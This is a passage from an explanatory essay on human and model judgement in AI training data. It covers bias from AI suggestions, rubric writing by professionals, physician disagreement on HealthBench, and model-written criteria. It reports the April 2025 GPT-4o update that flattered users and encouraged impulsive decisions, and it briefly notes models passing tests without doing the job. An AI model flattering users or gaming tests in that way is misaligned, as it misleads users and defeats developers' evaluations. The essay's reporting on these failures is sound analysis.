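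The human labels work like gold questions for the models. But language models also wrote the notes and helped with the checking, and a mistake the models share could pass every test, so it is important to know how easily a suggestion sways the person checking it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also overruled fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click.

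People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes. Participants caught 82% of the figures with altered digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without them.

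Whether checking helps also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of a model's wrong choices but also overturn 10% of its right ones. If the model is right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons, they fix 120 mistakes and introduce 80, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If it is right on 950, they fix 30 and introduce 95, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. With these reviewers, checking stops being useful once the model is about 86% accurate.

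A requester can measure both rates by planting suggestions it knows to be right or wrong. It can also have people judge some comparisons before they see the model's choice. Adding reviewers is less useful. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that mistakes are more systematic when people start from suggested labels, and warn that agreement rates can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

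### Users judge as they chat

When users compare two models' answers as they chat, Cai and Li judge how attentive the users are by how often they prefer the stronger model's answer. The stronger model should be only moderately better, because a far weaker model's answers make poor training data.

The method assumes that a user pays the same attention to every comparison, but Cai and Li suggest that people may read long answers less carefully. They also propose rewarding attentive users with points or badges. These rewards could give users a reason to guess which answer the company expects them to choose, which is also a problem with paying workers to match one another.

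An attentive user can also have poor judgement. If the stronger model flatters people more, a user who always picks the more flattering answer will seem very attentive.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting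 sycophancy.

A change in weights can have this effect even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Raising the thumbs signal's weight to 40% makes the flattering answer win by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

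OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. The thumbs data were probably one cause among several. The company had said in a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before the release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. These testers were able to raise the alarm, which workers had no way to do when OpenAI's cheerful-fiction model went wrong in 2019.

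OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to hold back a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Gold questions suit these sycophancy tests because a developer can write prompts in which the user is plainly wrong and, for each new version, check whether its reply corrects the error.

### Professionals write the criteria

A professional can also list what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and a model can then check answers against this list, which developers call a rubric. For The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this and related work. 科技迷M (2026) published his report in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Dzieza explains that models improved quickly at programming because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for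 a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics. Some write criteria, others grade the criteria, and others apply them to chatbots' answers. About 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week, according to the company, but projects can stop without warning.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for Scale AI, covering 1,100 questions about law and finance with between 10 and 30 criteria each. Every criterion had to be a single yes-or-no check, with a weight from −10 for a disastrous fault to 10 for something essential. A second expert reviewed and edited the work.

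When an expert leaves a criterion off the list for a question, the mistake affects every answer to it, whereas a careless worker spoils only one comparison. Suppose an expert scoring the email that cancels a gym membership gives 9 points for the correct notice period, 5 for staying under 80 words and 2 for a friendly tone. Answer A is short and friendly but ends the membership today, so it gets 7 of 16 points. Answer B is long and blunt but gives the correct notice, so it gets 9. If the expert forgets the notice period, A gets a perfect score and B gets nothing. Developers also train models on such lists. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes training data with an average of about 10 human-written criteria for each general question and 18 for each expert one.

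Experts agree more about criteria than about whether an answer meets them. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, but when two experts graded the same answers, their kappa was only 0.589. Two of the three language models tested agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. The 93.9% may overstate the quality of the criteria, because the experts were reviewing a finished list. Like Beck's participants, they may have accepted some items too readily, and accepting the items on a list doesn't show what is missing from it.

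Doctors disagreed at least as much over HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of these cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.37.

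Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing detail would reduce disagreement only slightly, though, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

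Clearer criteria help in some cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports that people grading physics exams agreed closely on whether a student had drawn the right trajectory, but much less on whether the student had chosen the right principles. Clear criteria can also lead judges to agree on the wrong thing, a complaint Aroyo and Welty had made about detailed guidelines. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model rewrote the criteria that five model judges disagreed about most. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts.

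### Whether models can write the criteria too

Expert criteria are expensive, so developers also have models write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written criteria on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Two people drafted criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept what they agreed on. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 58% of the time with its own criteria and 85% with the human ones. Six other models gained between 22 and 28 percentage points with the human criteria.

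In one example, a user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings. The human criteria required recognising that the user had not given an interest rate. The model's criteria covered only the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. The researchers picked pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better presented, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

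Good criteria did not prevent every mistake. One model judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the criteria required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Developers can catch such mistakes by comparing some of the model's verdicts on each criterion with an expert's.

*DoGBench* (2026), a test of software documentation, reports a more favourable result for models. The criteria that models wrote covered 90.9% of those the software's maintainers had written independently, and experts often accepted extra criteria that they had not thought of themselves. But the models worked from writing principles that experts had reviewed, so people had already set much of the standard.

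When a model writes the judging criteria, scores can also depend on which set of criteria it happens to produce. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the same model wrote three sets for each programming task. Scores varied about four times as much between sets as between repeated judgements with one set. Repeating the judgement therefore does little to make scores more reliable. It is better to use several sets, or to have a person compare them and settle the differences.

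### How much still depends on people

Research on human annotation arguably matters less than it did. In maths and programming, developers can reward a model automatically when its answer matches a known solution or its code passes a test. For other tasks, a model can judge answers against written principles, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Claude models explained*, by the data-labelling company Toloka, says that Anthropic's published principles help to generate preference rankings for Claude. A developer using these methods has fewer workers to recruit, pay and check, so research on approval rates or piecework is less useful to it.

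But people still choose the principles and write the tests, and a model can pass a test without doing the job, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also point out that simple rules cannot capture many complicated preferences. Developers also need human judgements to decide which model to trust as a judge. Akyürek and colleagues compared several models with experts and chose a cheap one that agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The older research on writing questions, testing judges and interpreting disagreement is still useful for this work, even when far fewer people take part.

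Documents from 2026 indicate that laboratories still use human preferences. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for later stages of training in a summary of the data behind its Gemini models. The list is nearly identical to one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, so it may be standard wording. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' training and testing, has a section on crowd workers, and so does its card for Sonnet 5.

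These entries do not establish how much of the preference data comes from people. They are consistent with a company that still buys comparisons in bulk and has a large workforce to manage, but also with one that uses a small set of human judgements to check its models' labels. The latter needs fewer people, but each of their mistakes could affect thousands of labels.
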